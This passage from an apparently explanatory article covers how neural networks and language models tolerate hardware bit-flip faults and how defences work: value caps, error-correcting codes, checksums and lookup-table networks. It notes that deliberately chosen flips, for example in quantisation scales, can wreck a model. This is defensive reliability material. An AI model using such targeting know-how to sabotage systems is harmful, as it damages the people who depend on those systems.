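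Changing super weights can be as harmful as losing them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights they had ranked highest by size in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy fell to about 26%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%.

### Random and chosen faults

Random faults seldom hit a super weight. OLMo-1B has nine super weights among its 1.28 billion weights, so a random fault would hit one about once in 140 million times. By contrast, about one in 16 random bit flips in bfloat16 weights hits the top exponent bit. Random flips therefore ruin a model mainly by creating extreme values, and super weights matter most when someone deliberately chooses where the faults occur.

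An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can ruin a network even when its number format rules out enormous weights. In the 2019 paper *Bit-Flip Attack*, 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips had hardly any effect. Results averaged over random faults therefore don't show that a network can withstand an attacker. That requires a worst-case guarantee, such as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound. Voting among three copies helps only if the attacker can't corrupt two of them.

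### Limiting values to a normal range

One defence is to record the largest value each layer produces on ordinary inputs and cap anything above it. With a cap of 10, an error of 10^38 becomes an error of about 10, which the rest of the network may tolerate. Some activation functions have a built-in limit. When Bacellar and colleagues compared small networks, those with ReLU, which has no upper limit, failed at the lowest error rates, while those with a step function, which has only two possible outputs, tolerated the highest.

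A cap does not catch wrong values inside the normal range, such as a number with its sign reversed, or errors that enter the residual sum after the cap. Models with super weights also need some huge activations, and a cap high enough to preserve them would let large errors through.

Storing weights as integers also limits these faults. Sun and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and both kept nearly 100% of their performance after two flips in a weight. But these formats usually need a scale, a number that converts many integers back into real values. If a layer has a single floating-point scale, one flip in it can multiply the whole layer's output. In a layer with ten million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, only one bit in two million belongs to the scale or offset. A random fault is therefore unlikely to hit them, but they are an obvious target for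 an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

Huang and colleagues used integers only in the sensitive narrowing matrices of Phi. On the science questions, accuracy after a fault rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change therefore raises average accuracy only if faults strike at least 39% of runs. Real faults are far rarer, so saving memory or time would be a better reason for it.

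### Error-correcting codes

Memory can store extra check bits with each number. A common code corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two, but cannot tell which two flipped. In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) set a weight to zero when the code detects two flips, which turns a wrong value into a missing one. They tested this on a small digit-reading network with 80,680 weights. With 10% of bits flipped, accuracy was more than 300% higher than with the code alone, but the method needed 47.5% more chip area.

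The method can fail in two ways. First, three flips can look like one, so the code may change the weight to another wrong value. A 16-bit weight needs six check bits, and at an error rate of 10%, about 38% of these 22-bit groups would have three or more flips. Raji and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their two kinds of test by allowing at most two flips per weight. Second, zeroing is safe only for ordinary weights. In a language model, setting a super weight to zero could cause the collapse that the code is meant to prevent.

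The code is much stronger at realistic error rates. If flips are independent and occur at a rate of 10^-8, a model with seven billion weights would almost never have two flips in the same weight. At 10^-5, about 160 weights would have two. One particle can also flip neighbouring bits together, which makes double errors more common than they would be if flips were independent. The code protects only stored numbers, so it does not detect errors in calculations. Huang and colleagues add that not every GPU, or every memory on a chip, has full error correction.

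### Checks that detect corruption

Checksums can detect errors in calculations. Suppose a layer multiplies two tokens' signals, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The results are (5, 2) and (11, 4), which add up to (16, 6). The computer can get the same total by adding the signals first, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that sum by the matrix. If a fault changes the 11 to 75, the two totals no longer match.

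If the fault is in the matrix, however, the totals still agree. For example, if the 2 in the matrix changes to 66, both methods give (400, 6). This kind of checksum therefore misses a corrupted weight unless the system also stores a separate checksum of the weights.

Checking every matrix multiplication takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues checked only multiplications by matrices that narrow the signal or keep its width. These make up about 31% of the matrix multiplication work, and protecting them prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss caused by faults.

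They also tried producing the first token of an answer twice and comparing the results. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults in calculations and delayed the first token by only 3.4%. It failed when an earlier fault had corrupted the cache, because both attempts read the same bad entries. A corrupted weight would likewise be a shared cause of failure. The method also does not check later tokens.

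Another approach is to watch the network's outputs. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) trained a small second network to recognize unusual patterns in an image classifier's scores. For example, a fault might make the classifier label a picture of a 5 as a 7, while the other scores still look like those of a 5. The detector has at most about 1% as many weights as the classifier. Across five classifiers, it caught 91–95% of the wrong answers that faults caused and raised false alarms on 2.6–12% of correct ones.

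Those rates would be a problem if faults are rare. If a fault causes one wrong answer per million images, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% means about 26,000 false alarms for each real one. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and running the image again after an alarm, which may be acceptable on a spacecraft but take too much computing time in a busy data centre. They tested only image classifiers. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens at every step may not have such regular patterns.

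After an alarm, the damage still has to be located. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) proposes a method for language models that compares internal signals with those of a clean copy, if one exists. Otherwise, the method disturbs the residual paths and infers the damaged region from how the model's errors change. The second approach is more useful because an operator with a clean copy can simply reload the weights. However, finding the damaged region does not recover the original weights.

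### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues argue for networks that contain no large numbers. In the networks they favour, each unit reads a few bits and looks up its one-bit output in a table. A unit with six inputs has a table of 2^6 = 64 entries, so one flipped entry changes its output for only one of the 64 input patterns. A flipped bit in an ordinary weight usually affects far more inputs, and the error can be enormous.

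The lookup networks were compared with ordinary ones on four small tasks: reading digits, classifying pictures of clothing, recognizing spoken keywords and detecting faulty machines by sound. Networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights did no better than guessing at error rates of around 10^-5, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about 10^-3. The lookup networks lost about 2% of their accuracy when a tenth of their bits were flipped and 8% when a fifth were. They fell to guessing only when half the bits were flipped.

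Passive redundancy is most effective here because each fault stays small and the final count of votes for each class can outweigh it. But the tests covered only independent bit flips in stored tables, not errors in the circuit that counts the votes or damage to many neighbouring bits at once. Lookup networks can also be slightly less accurate when they have no faults, and nobody has yet built a large language model entirely from them.
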